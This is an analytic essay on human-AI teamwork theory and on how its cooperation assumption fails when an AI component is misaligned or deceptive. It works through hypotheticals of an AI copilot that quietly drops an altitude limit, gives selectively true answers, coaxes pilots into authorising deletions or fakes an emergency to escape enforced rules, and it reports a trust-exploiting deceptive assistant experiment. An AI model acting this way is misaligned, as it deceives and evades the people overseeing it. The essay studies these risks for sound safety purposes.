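# Joint cognitive system analysis when an AI component may be misaligned or deceptive

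## What joint cognitive system analysis takes for granted

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines that do mental work together, such as pilots with an autopilot or a doctor with a diagnostic program. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began the field in the early 1980s. Its central idea is the joint cognitive system, a group of people and machines that pursue goals and control a process together and are analysed as one unit. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed a related tradition, distributed cognition. He treats thinking as a process spread across people, tools and records, and traces it by following information from one to the next.

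Both traditions were developed to deal with components that break, misread and forget. An AI model may also pursue a goal its users did not ask for, and may make false statements about its own work that further that goal. Whether the older methods can handle this depends on what they assume about a system's components.

### Why the unit became the pair

In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods contrasted their approach with earlier studies of man-machine systems, which worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. They wanted to describe what the human and machine together know and do. They define a cognitive system as one that is goal oriented and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. People meet this definition, and machines might. Hollnagel and Woods write that the man-machine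 system as a whole "is definitely a cognitive system" (quoted in the blog post *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, 2017).

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) gives the clearest practical reason for the shift. It imagines a computer consultant of a kind that developers were then building, which asks the user for data and offers a solution that the user accepts or overrides. Designers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually right. Woods looked at the user and machine together and found that the user had become the machine's interface with the world and had to filter out bad solutions without any help from the design. The user was also responsible for the outcome but could only accept or reject what the machine offered. Some users would reject everything, and others would stop overriding because they risked too much if they were wrong. In one of his examples, a program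 lays out a chip's circuit but leaves five wires undone, and the engineer, who has no idea why it put anything where it did, must rethink the whole problem to finish the job. A pair like that can do worse than the machine alone, so testing the machine alone is not enough to establish how the pair will perform.

Hutchins came to the same unit by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the operators of its steam plant, but became absorbed in the navigation team on the bridge. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) moves the unit of analysis "out beyond the skin of the individual person" and treats the team as one computing system. He argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. Groups sometimes do worse than a person working alone, and in his computer simulations more communication did not always help.

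### A position fix, and what it takes on trust

A ship near land must keep checking its position. On the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, a team of up to ten people usually did this every three minutes as the ship entered San Diego harbour. Charles Bazerman retells the cycle in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book. In the list below, "on trust" marks each point where someone assumes a report is sincere.

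1. A voice on the intercom gives the moment. Two bearing-takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them through a device with a compass scale.
2. They speak the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge. On trust: that each number is the one on the scale, and that it belongs to the landmark named.
3. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud to the plotter. On trust: that these are the numbers the recorder heard.
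4. The plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship lies in the small triangle where the three lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of water and records it. On trust: the depth.
5. The navigator and an assistant read the chart and the log and give orders to the helm. On trust: that the chart shows what the bearings gave.

Nobody in this chain takes accuracy for granted. *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins's study of several such teams, reports surprisingly high rates of error, virtually all of which the teams caught and corrected themselves. They could do this partly because they plotted three lines of position. Two are enough to fix a position, and the third is added so that a wrong bearing enlarges the triangle the lines form. Team members also overheard one another, and because sailors start by taking bearings and move up to plotting them, whoever receives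 a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. According to the paper, a person needs access to the behaviour, knowledge of how it should go, attention and a suitable perspective to detect an error; it does not list suspicion of motive.

A lying bearing-taker could have defeated this check, because the triangle tests whether the bearings agree with one another, and a liar can make them agree. Suppose the port bearing-taker has two landmarks, one 1,000 yards due north and one 1,000 yards to the north-west, while a colleague to starboard sights a tower due east. The true port bearings are 000 and 315 degrees. If the port bearing-taker reports 006 and 319, the three lines still cross in a tight triangle, less than 20 yards on its longest side, about 100 yards west of the ship. The honest starboard bearing then supports a false position. Information that does not pass through the liar,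 such as the depth, the radar, or an implausible jump from the last fix, could expose the error. The *Palau*'s team compared such information with the visual bearings from time to time to find mistakes, which also gave it some protection against lying.

Diagnosing an error depends even more on the goodwill of the person who made it. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who had to work out at noon how much farther west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster pointed out that the ship could not reach that mark and return in time. To explain such an error, the expert assumes the novice was trying to get the right answer, reconstructs his reasoning, and finds what knowledge was missing. If the person wanted a different answer, the expert will infer a gap in knowledge that does not exist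 and recommend more teaching, which will not help.

### The cooperation assumption

Joint cognitive system analysis assumes that every component serves the system's goals, however clumsily, and that every component reports honestly on both the world and itself. The field has no single name for these two assumptions, so this report calls them the cooperation assumption. Later work wrote much of it down as the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to work together and stay predictable. Either assumption can fail without the other. A bearing-taker on a ship who openly refuses to go on violates the first. One who misses a landmark and invents a plausible number to avoid delaying the position fix violates the second, while wanting the ship safe as much as anyone does.

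Hollnagel and Woods tacitly assume shared goals. Their definition gives goals to the system as a whole and does not mention whether the parts hold them too. Woods was more explicit in 1985. He put the human in charge, described the machine consultant as working like a member of staff, and held that good advice helps users achieve their own goals. He did not consider a machine with aims of its own, but he did discuss the aims of the people behind it. He had heard developers worry that explanations of the program's reasoning would help competitors copy it, or would make users so skilled that they could leave and compete with the firm.

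Hutchins asks why the bearing-taker should cooperate and answers, "Because adequate performance is the currency of social interaction" (quoted in the blog post *Performance as language of social interaction*, 2020). Each bearing is part of the computation and also a message to shipmates, so wanting their good opinion is a motive for doing the job properly. Bazerman thought that there was more to explain, even for people. He wrote that military discipline could not be the whole answer, because crews on merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way. He also observed that everyone's welfare depends on each person doing the assigned job. This may be the best defence of assuming cooperation, because a bearing-taker who runs the ship aground is in danger along with everyone else. Neither motive obviously carries over to an AI model, which has no shipmates and is not at risk of drowning.

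The founders knew that parts fail. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) is a state-of-the-art report devoted to error. Hutchins admired how a team carries on by redistributing the work when a member fails, but in the extracts gathered in *Social Structure and Goal Structure* (2020), he means failure "for lack of knowledge".

Early writers say less about honesty. Seifert and Hutchins write that bearings are "simply reported", and they criticise inattention, since people who treat a bearing as three bare digits miss errors they could have caught. Woods goes further and wants users to weigh the machine's output as "evidence or testimony". He warns that this output quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards or against some answer, even when it is a sensitive detector.

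In a hypothetical example, an alarm that sounds for 90% of faults and 10% of normal states raises the odds of a fault ninefold when it sounds (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the same detector's threshold is lowered until it sounds for 99.5% of faults and 50% of normal states, an alarm only roughly doubles the odds. A user who knows about this bias can allow for it as long as it stays constant. If a component is biased one way under test and another way in use, its test record is a poor guide to how much to trust its next report. Woods's warning is therefore the closest the founding texts come to a theory of unreliable testimony, though it covers bias better than strategic behavior.

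Recent writing on human-AI teams states both claims more explicitly than the founders did. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws on team research that defines a team partly by its common goals, and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, defines human-AI collaboration as work towards shared goals. By these definitions an AI model with other goals is not a teammate, but that doesn't help the people who have to work with it. The approach in Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) depends a good deal on honesty. People and machines are to build a shared picture of the task and of each other's part in it, and the machine contributes by explaining itself, with statements such as "My current objective is to identify all anomalies." If that statement is false, the human's picture of the machine will not match its behaviour. The best-known objection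 to the team metaphor, from Ben Shneiderman, is about designers who promise a teammate and cannot deliver one, rather than about machines that deceive. The National Academies quote him asking whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed".

### Four kinds of component

The bearing-taker's post is enough to separate the cases that matter.

| Component | What happens at the sight | Which claim fails | What helps |
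|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | Fog hides the landmark, and the bearing-taker reports this | Neither | Another landmark or sensor |
| Mistaken | The bearing-taker sights the wrong tower and reports it in good faith | Neither | Cross-checks, correction, teaching |
| Misaligned but open | The bearing-taker wants the ship to turn back, says so, and stops work | Shared goals | Persuasion, overruling, replacement |
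| Misaligned and deceptive | The bearing-taker wants the ship to turn back and reports bearings that put it near a shoal | Both | Evidence that does not pass through the bearing-taker |

A single wrong number is not enough to tell whether the bearing-taker was mistaken or lying. A pattern of errors helps somewhat, because honest mistakes tend to increase with the difficulty of the task, whereas deceptive reports favour one outcome and should become less frequent when somebody can check them. But a badly mounted compass also skews readings in one direction, so a consistent bias is weak evidence of deceit unless it varies with who is watching. Even that variation may have an innocent explanation, since people also take more care when they are watched. A false self-report is not proof of deceit either, because a component can be wrong about itself.

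Neither "misaligned" nor "deceptive" implies malice or consciousness, and a component need not have a mind to be misaligned. A misaligned component pursues goals, or shows stable tendencies, that differ from what developers or users intended. Observers can establish a stable tendency from behaviour by changing the circumstances and checking whether the same unwanted result recurs. This approach is already present in the founding texts. Hutchins, for example, does not commit himself on what kind of computation goes on inside the sailors, beyond its being part of a larger one. Deception requires more, because the component must produce false beliefs in others that serve its own aim. An investigator therefore needs evidence of the aim as well as of the falsehood.

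### Three questions for any joint system

The official goal of the *Palau*'s team is a safe passage, but an analyst should also ask which outcome each component's behaviour actually favours. The secretive developers Woods describes show why the analyst should also consider the goals of the people who built or supplied the component.

What counts as an error depends on whose goal the action is judged against. Seifert and Hutchins measure error against an expected process or result. By that measure the false bearing of 319 is an error, even though it serves the bearing-taker, who wants the ship to turn back. An investigator who mistakes it for an honest slip will prescribe retraining.

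Another question is who controls what, and on what evidence. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, set conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. The human needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Understanding and prediction may both depend on what the system itself reports. If those reports are false, the human can hold every formal power and still be misled about the situation and what the system will do.

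In 2026 these questions affect ordinary decisions, such as whether to accept an AI agent's word that a job is finished. Xu notes that AI systems, unlike older software, can start actions themselves and can give unpredictable and biased output. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Someone has to decide what such a model may access, whose account of its actions to believe, and whether to treat a bad result as a mistake. Distrust has drawbacks too. On some of the ships that Seifert and Hutchins studied, one qualified navigator's only task was to watch the others work, which made it more likely that someone would notice an error but left the team with one fewer person to do the work.

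## Cockpit automation and the duties of a team member

Modern airliners carry a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and steers the aircraft along it. Pilots sometimes cannot tell what it is doing or what it will do next. Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, treat this as a failure of teamwork. To identify what failed, they set out what team members owe one another under an agreement they call the Basic Compact.

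### A change of runway

Their cockpit example comes from a simulator study that Nadine Sarter and Woods published in 2000. As a pilot prepares to descend, air traffic control clears the flight to land on runway 24 left, with altitude limits along the way, and the pilot programs all of this into the automation. Then some equipment fails, and the controllers move the landing to the parallel runway, 24 right. The pilot enters the new runway, and the automation acknowledges it and begins to fly the new approach. It also deletes every altitude limit the pilot had entered, because its designers made each new entry erase the previous one. The limits still apply, but the only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the displays.

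Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or never understood the deletion. The other 14 eventually noticed it, but only 2 of them recovered before the aircraft exceeded a limit. The sample is small, but individual carelessness is a poor explanation for 16 failures out of 18.

Nobody in this scenario wants the aircraft at the wrong altitude. The deletion is an error relative to the clearance, even though the software is operating as specified. The pilots had full authority to intervene throughout, but most of them found out too late to use it effectively.

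Klein and colleagues trace the problem to what the pilot took for granted. A human copilot who heard about the new runway would have kept the altitude limits, because the choice of runway doesn't affect them. Partners rely on such shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which they keep testing and repairing as they work. This common ground lets them predict each other's actions, a condition the chapter calls interpredictability.

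Common ground often fails when one partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know that he ought to know it, so he never asks, and the first partner takes his silence as confirmation. In another simulator exercise, a crew suspected that one wing was losing fuel, which would make the aircraft handle badly. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. The aircraft was handling poorly, but he was able to hold it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to confirm the leak. The first officer answered sincerely, but one who wanted to hide the leak would have given the same answer.

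### The compact, duty by duty

The duties below come from different parts of the chapter. Each is followed by what the automation did about it during the runway change.

1. Intend to work together, on something that neither partner could produce alone. The automation had no intentions of this kind, so it could neither keep this duty nor break it.
2. Align goals to some degree, usually by relaxing a short-term aim for the sake of a longer-term one. The automation flew towards the target it had, the new runway, and had no way to represent why the limits mattered.
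3. Stay predictable, which means acting "neither capriciously nor unobservably". An engineer who knew the rule could have predicted the deletion exactly. The pilots expected something else, and the displays barely changed, so for them the automation failed this duty.
4. Repair common ground on detecting that it has broken down. The automation failed here too. It had no model of what the pilot believed, and so nothing to compare with the facts.
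5. Signal inability or unwillingness to take a full part. The automation gave no warning that it could not carry the limits over. The chapter has a worse case, in which ice builds up on a wing and the automation silently compensates until it nears the end of its authority. The crew then takes over late and unprepared.
6. Announce withdrawal. The automation gave up part of its job, holding the aircraft to the limits, and two indications vanished.

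Team members also have smaller duties, such as acknowledging a message and restating what they take it to mean. The automation acknowledged the runway change, which probably made things worse. When a person acts on a message, others usually infer that the person has understood it, and Klein and colleagues regard that inference as mostly safe. The automation acted on the runway change without understanding anything, so the same inference misled the pilots.

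All of these failures came from incapacity. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation of their day, or on the horizon, could enter fully into the compact. The best they could imagine was a partner like a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating, and they wanted designers to narrow the gap. In the same year, Klein, Woods and others turned the analysis into ten challenges for making automation a "team player", including modelling the partner's intentions, revealing one's own, accepting redirection and helping to manage attention. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) still cites the list in discussing what an AI system must do to contribute to shared work.

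### The same descent with a more capable partner

Language models have removed much of this incapacity. They can acknowledge an instruction, restate it, ask about missing information and describe their own progress. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), who study interacting software agents, recognize these abilities but warn that fluent interaction does not establish shared understanding or aligned incentives.

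Suppose an airline installs an AI copilot that can perform every duty in the compact but has a stable tendency, unintended by its developers, to save fuel. One of the altitude limits requires the aircraft to pass a point 30 nautical miles from the runway at or below 7,000 feet. A steady three-degree descent would pass that point at about 9,500 feet and burn less fuel, because the aircraft would stay longer in thin air with its engines near idle. The controllers change the runway. The copilot confirms 24 right, reads back the name of the new approach, mentions the crosswind and offers to start the landing checklist. It also drops the 7,000-foot limit. When the pilot asks whether the new approach is loaded, the copilot answers that it is, which is true, as is everything else it has said.

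| Duty | What the fuel-saving copilot does | Would the pilot see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to work together | Does good work on everything except the limit | Hardly, because most of the evidence points the other way |
| Align goals | Gives way wherever fuel is not at stake | Only when fuel and the clearance conflict and somebody checks the height |
| Stay predictable | Behaves identically on every routine descent | Only once the aircraft is too high |
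| Repair common ground | Corrects all of the pilot's mistaken beliefs but one | No, since a false belief feels the same as a true one |
| Signal inability or unwillingness | Keeps quiet, or reports that the limit would not load | Silence shows nothing, and the false report looks like a technical fault |
| Announce withdrawal | Keeps quiet | No, because the missing announcement was the only sign |

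A breach is also easier to see in some activities than in others. Klein and colleagues note that a relay runner who refuses the baton is noticed at once. On a motorway, it is easier to verify that a driver has broken the compact than that he is keeping it, because keeping it looks like ordinary driving. In American football, so much of the coordination is hidden that it can be hard to tell whether players are keeping the compact, although a lapse tends to show sooner where one player's action depends closely on another's. A lapse during the descent also shows eventually, because the altimeter and the controllers' radar will indicate that the aircraft is too high, but 12 of the pilots in the simulator noticed the problem and still ran out of time.

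In conversation, people signal that they are keeping the compact by taking their turn, showing that they have understood, repairing misunderstandings and looking interested. Between people, these signs are reasonable evidence because they take attention, and most people soon stop making the effort once they lose interest. A language model produces them readily whatever else it is doing, so they are much weaker evidence about an AI copilot.

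Klein and colleagues describe an ideal partner that warns the pilot about consequences the pilot might not anticipate. To do this, it needs a model of what the pilot expects, is watching and is likely to miss. A copilot with that model could also pick the limit it can drop without anyone noticing. Klein and colleagues also admire the flight controllers at Johnson Space Center, who listened in on a colleague's radio loop to judge whether they could interrupt. The same skill would reveal when a colleague was too busy to catch a mistake. Mirsky and colleagues note that modelling other minds supports cooperation and also enables deception. The coordination skills that designers were trying to give machines in 2004 would therefore make a deceptive partner more convincing and help it choose when to deceive, which older automation was too crude to do.

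An AI teammate could also give false reassurance. *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, by Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, draws on animal signals for ideas about ordering communities of software agents. Some animals display to show that they are still with the group, especially after a fight or before going off alone, and the paper suggests that agents could likewise signal allegiance when they step outside their normal bounds. It also says that a display predicts behaviour only with some probability. An agent that had secretly stopped cooperating would have most reason to signal allegiance when its behaviour looked odd. People may be easy to reassure. Studies cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* find that people respond better to AI that seems warm and competent, and Mirsky and colleagues point out that a system can appear warm and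 confident without being competent.

The usual remedies for misunderstanding do not help much here. One is to have the receiver of a message report back what it has understood. Klein and colleagues doubted that this works well even among honest people, since nobody reports a gap they are unaware of, and preferred to explain the overall purpose of a request. An explanation helps a willing partner fill the gaps, but the fuel-saving copilot would also learn from it what the pilot cares about most and is therefore likely to check.

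### A partner built to mislead

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of such a partner. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer. The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score, using a model of how the players' trust would change. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player who had been most accurate so far.

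The researchers tried two models of trust. The simpler one starts from an earlier account in which a person's trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. If the assistant has been right *s* times and wrong *f* times, average trust is

(1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*)

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly successes and failures affect the person. Take both as 1 for illustration. A newcomer whose first answer is wrong drops from 0.50 to 0.33. An assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones stands at 0.75, and a further wrong answer only takes it down to 0.69. On this model, a record of good service makes each later lie cheaper.

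Both versions of the attack harmed the teams. The more dangerous one used a neural network, which predicted the players' behaviour better than the formula did, so the arithmetic above is at best a rough guide to what people do. The players gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its failures mounted. They also learned the truth after every round, which pilots and office workers seldom do, yet the attacks still did damage. The experiment shows that a program can use a fairly modest model of its partners' trust against them, but it does not show whether an AI model would come to act like this by itself, since the researchers gave the assistant its goal.

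### A compact without a common goal

Klein and colleagues require only that cooperation serve each partner's own ends, not that partners want the same thing. Drivers on a motorway share no goal beyond getting somewhere safely, and people in an angry argument keep the compact for as long as they want the argument to continue. This makes the cooperation assumption weaker, and more plausible, than a demand for shared goals. An AI copilot that preferred to save fuel could be a good partner if it stated that preference and then flew the clearance.

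But an AI copilot, unlike drivers or Hutchins's sailors, does not share the danger it creates. Klein and colleagues also require more of machines than of drivers. A software agent has to "understand and accept the joint goals of the enterprise", and if the agent may be misaligned, we can't be sure it does.

They also acknowledge that the compact can be strong or weak. International peacekeeping missions may struggle to maintain it, and some teams simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complicated coordination. Simplifying coordination is also sensible for people who doubt their AI partner, and some already do it. The workers interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) had an AI agent in their team chats, found it opaque, and struggled to judge how far to trust it. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as hiring discussions, to private chats without the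 agent. A pilot could similarly re-enter every altitude limit by hand after a runway change. Both precautions give up some of the AI's help, and the pilot would have to do the extra work at a busy point in the flight.

### Rules that do not need the partner's consent

Klein and colleagues consider malice only briefly, when they discuss policies. They use "policy" to mean a rule that people set for a software agent and that something outside the agent enforces, so "malicious and buggy agents" can no more exempt themselves from it than well-behaved ones can. People can change a policy while the system is running, without rewriting the agent's code or relying on its cooperation. For the actions that a policy covers, people no longer need to assume that the agent will cooperate.

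When someone can name the dangerous action in advance, an external rule is a better safeguard than mutual understanding. In the runway change, a separate part of the flight computer could block the deletion of an altitude limit until the pilot has seen the limit on the display and confirmed the deletion. With this rule, most of the 16 pilots who failed would probably have succeeded. The rule would also stop the fuel-saving copilot from deleting the limit without the pilot's knowledge, and nobody would have to work out whether the copilot was a crude program or a deceptive one.

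The copilot can still talk the pilot into confirming. It might stress how much work the new approach involves and leave out that the old limits remain in force. The enforcer would then see a properly authorised deletion. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true, so a rule against false statements would not catch it. People can also write policies that require an agent to report its state and intentions, as Klein and colleagues suggest in a footnote. An enforcer can easily check that a report arrived, but it needs its own access to the facts to check that the report is true. It can check a report about altitude limits by comparing the list before and after, but it has no comparable record of why the copilot recommended one approach over another.

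In the 2004 account, people also decide how tight the rules should be, based on how competent they judge the agent to be, and the fuel-saving copilot has an excellent record on every flight where following the limits uses no extra fuel. In some of the research that Klein and colleagues cite, the system adjusts its policies as circumstances change, with no person involved. If good behaviour leads to looser rules, a partner that behaves well under tight rules will eventually be given more freedom.

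People give agents some freedom so that they can handle situations nobody foresaw, and very tight rules take that freedom away. Klein and colleagues mention a driver who breaks the rules of the road to rush someone to hospital and switches on the emergency blinkers to warn everyone else. An aircraft may likewise have to break an altitude limit to avoid a collision. If the policy makes an exception for emergencies, the enforcer needs evidence of the emergency that does not come from the copilot. Otherwise, the copilot can release itself from the rule by announcing an emergency.

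## Two cars in a convoy: formal theories of commitment

The Basic Compact requires a partner to announce that it is withdrawing. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) derived a similar duty in formal logic fourteen years earlier, from an account of what two agents must believe and want in order to act together. Other researchers later used the theory to build teams of simulated pilots. A formal theory's premises must be explicit, so readers can see exactly where this one assumes cooperation.

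### Why two good intentions are not enough

Bob is driving home from an unfamiliar place. Alice knows the way, so he follows her car until he recognises the road. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy like this with ordinary traffic, in which drivers also coordinate through signs and rules but do not form a team.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are considerate and honest, that each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and that both know this. Levesque and colleagues argue that the arrangement will not hold. If Alice realises that she was wrong about where Bob lives, she has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away and leaving Bob puzzled. If Bob recognises the road, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery, whatever Alice thinks. Even if neither happens, the possibility can cause trouble. When Alice makes an unexpected turn,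 Bob may conclude that she is lost and make other plans. When Bob stops with engine trouble, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way, and if he foresees this, he may be afraid to stop at all.

Levesque and colleagues tried and rejected an obvious repair, which is to treat the pair as a single agent that keeps a goal until the pair believes it achieved or impossible. Joint cognitive system analysis similarly treats people and machines as one unit. Levesque and colleagues rejected the definition because team members can come to believe different things. A person who discovers that a goal is impossible knows enough to stop. If only Alice discovers it, the pair ought to stop, but Bob doesn't know that. The theory therefore has to include what each member believes and wants.

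### Three definitions and a duty

Let *p* be the goal that Alice leads Bob until he knows his way. Let *q* be the pair's reason for wanting this, for example, that Bob wants to sleep at home tonight. The theory then needs three definitions.

- PGoal(Bob, *p*, *q*), a persistent goal. Bob believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. He goes on wanting it until he believes that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that *q* is false.
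- WAG(Alice, *p*, *q*), a weak achievement goal. Either Alice wants *p* and does not think it true yet, or she has privately concluded that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and wants to make this a mutual belief.
- JPG(Alice, Bob, *p*, *q*), a joint persistent goal. Alice and Bob mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both of them want it. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they also mutually believe that each has at least the weak achievement goal.

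Mutual belief means that each of them believes something, believes that the other believes it, believes that the other believes that they believe it, and so on without end. The 1990 version of the weak goal covered only the cases in which *p* is achieved or impossible. The version above, in which *p* can also become irrelevant because *q* is false, is the one in Stone (2005), *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, a set of university course slides.

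The duty to tell one's partner follows in four steps.

1. On the road, Alice realises that she does not know where Bob lives, so she believes that *p* is impossible.
2. In the theory, nobody can want something they believe impossible, so Alice stops wanting *p*.
3. Bob knows nothing about this, so the two do not yet mutually believe that *p* is impossible. The last clause of the joint persistent goal applies until they do, and it requires Alice to have the weak achievement goal.
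4. Alice can no longer satisfy the weak achievement goal by wanting *p*. Only the other half of its definition is left, so she must want Bob to know that *p* is impossible.

Alice has to keep trying until Bob knows. By the same argument, Bob has to signal when he recognises the road (*p* is achieved), and to tell Alice if a friend offers him a bed for the night and he no longer wants to go home (*q* is false). To keep the logic simple, Levesque and colleagues assume that the message can always get through eventually.

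They conclude from this that a party to a contract must achieve what it agreed to achieve and also be prepared to show the other party that it has. They think this explains why contracts normally name concrete deliverables, and why a contract that only required somebody to think about something would be strange.

Under the theory, Bob should also keep following Alice even if he suspects that she has given up, because she still has a weak achievement goal if she has given up and is about to tell him. Levesque and colleagues consider this rational because Bob can count on Alice to tell him if he is wasting his time, and because the convoy would break up whenever anything odd happened if they both quit at the first doubt.

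### Wanting the partner to succeed

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops a rival theory, SharedPlans, that doesn't use joint intentions. In its main example, a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They must agree on how to make the dessert, but neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, and any of the plans may still be incomplete when they start to cook.

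The theory adds a distinction between two kinds of intention. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. Intending this doesn't get the lasagna made, but it gives her a reason to help him, keep him informed, and fit her plan around his. If both need the same pan at six o'clock, she raises it with him. Levesque and colleagues had already concluded that partners will not knowingly make each other's part impossible. Grosz and Kraus make concern for the partner's part a separate component of the plan, and base helping on it.

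In the convoy, this intention would make Alice slow down when a traffic light separates the two cars. A driver who intended only to lead could keep going and still fulfill that intention.

### From logic to helicopters

Milind Tambe's team at the University of Southern California wrote programs to fly up to eight attack helicopters at a time in a military training simulator. At first the programmers wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they could foresee. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* reports that the helicopter teams kept failing in situations nobody had foreseen. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the other helicopters waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned a needless detour around it.

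Tambe's remedy was STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork based on the joint persistent goal. A pilot that wants the team to begin a task sends a request, and the joint goal forms only if every other pilot confirms. Once a pilot has asked or confirmed, it must tell the others if it discovers that the task is finished, impossible or irrelevant, so the commander in the first example would have had to announce that the fight was over. Pilots also track whether their teammates can still do their parts. If the only scout crashes, the team replans and another pilot can volunteer to replace it.

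STEAM also deals with matters that the logic leaves out. Sending messages uses resources and carries risks, so each pilot weighs these against the danger of the team losing coordination. The next task may require more information than the news that the last one is over, so a scout includes the enemy's coordinates in its report. Tambe also borrowed from SharedPlans, mainly to handle tasks that nobody has taken on yet. He used the same rules for a transport mission with up to sixteen pilots and for simulated robot soccer, which is good evidence that they capture something general about honest teams.

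### The premise that fails

In STEAM, a confirmation is good evidence of commitment because the programmers gave the pilots the same teamwork rules, under which a pilot that sends a confirmation also takes on the commitment. Grosz and Kraus also present their theory as a specification for building agents, and insist that designers must build in collaboration from the start. Gal and Grosz (2022), looking back on this research in *Multi-Agent Systems*, note that its models are defined so that everyone on the team shares a goal.

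Now suppose that Alice says yes to Bob but means to lead him somewhere else. The theory assumes that agents are never wrong about their own beliefs and goals, so Alice knows that she does not want *p* and does not believe that they both want it. Without that mutual belief there is no joint persistent goal. The four-step argument starts from such a goal, so it places no duty on Alice. The argument is still valid, but Bob cannot tell that it does not cover his case. Levesque and colleagues concede in their conclusion that their account gives no criteria for avoiding deception or recognising true commitment. It does, however, state precisely what Bob would have to recognise.

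Bob's patience is now a disadvantage, because an odd turn by Alice could mean two things. She may have given up and not yet told him, in which case he should keep following. Or she may never have been committed, in which case he owes her nothing and should stop. Bob cannot tell from the car behind which is true.

Asking Alice may not help either. Suppose that Bob is 95% sure of her beforehand, and that a committed Alice always says yes. If an uncommitted Alice would refuse 90% of the time, her "yes" is informative:

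0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.995

Bob is now about 99.5% sure. If an uncommitted Alice would always say yes, the 0.10 becomes 1 and his confidence stays at 0.95. Asking again, or asking for a more detailed promise, doesn't help if she would give that too. An AI model that agrees to nearly every ordinary request is closer to the Alice who always says yes, so its agreement to a task is weak evidence of what it will do.

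Bob learns more about Alice's commitment from actions that committed and uncommitted drivers would take at different rates. Under SharedPlans, a committed Alice intends that Bob succeed, so she should try to keep him in sight, for example by slowing down after a traffic light. If a committed Alice would do this 90% of the time and an uncommitted one 30% of the time, seeing her do it raises Bob's confidence that she is committed from 95% to about 98%. The gain disappears if Alice knows what Bob is looking for and slows down for that reason.

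The theories themselves don't use these percentages, because in them an agent either believes something or does not. Grosz and Kraus wanted to add probabilities to express doubt about whether an agent *can* do what it intends. Doubt about whether the agent really intends it is harder to include. Levesque and colleagues note that suspicion at any level destroys the mutual belief that a joint commitment needs, even if Alice is sincere and Bob only thinks that she thinks he is suspicious. Their example is international treaties, whose parties rely on verification to calm suspicions as they arise. Taken strictly, this means that a supervisor who suspects an AI agent of having other goals has no joint commitment with it, however good the agent may be. That seems too strict for practical use, since people often work well with partners they have some doubts about.

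### Meanings that nobody can check

By the late 1990s, the same difficulty had become a practical problem for standards bodies, which needed an agreed meaning for each type of message so that programs from different makers could exchange them. One prominent standard, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined meanings by the sender's state of mind. Under such a definition, a program that sends an "inform" message complies only if it believes what the message states. This sincerity condition amounts to half of the cooperation assumption.

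In 1998 Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge each objected that nobody outside the program could check such a condition. Wooldridge (1999) restates his objection in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. Engineers know how to check a program against a specification, such as a rule about the sender, but nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's sort to an arbitrary program, so there was nothing definite to check. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, adds that most applications combine independent programs built in different ways, whose beliefs and intentions nobody can determine uniformly. A program may have no list of beliefs in its memory, and its designer can then credit it with whatever beliefs the standard calls for, so that every message it sends counts as sincere.

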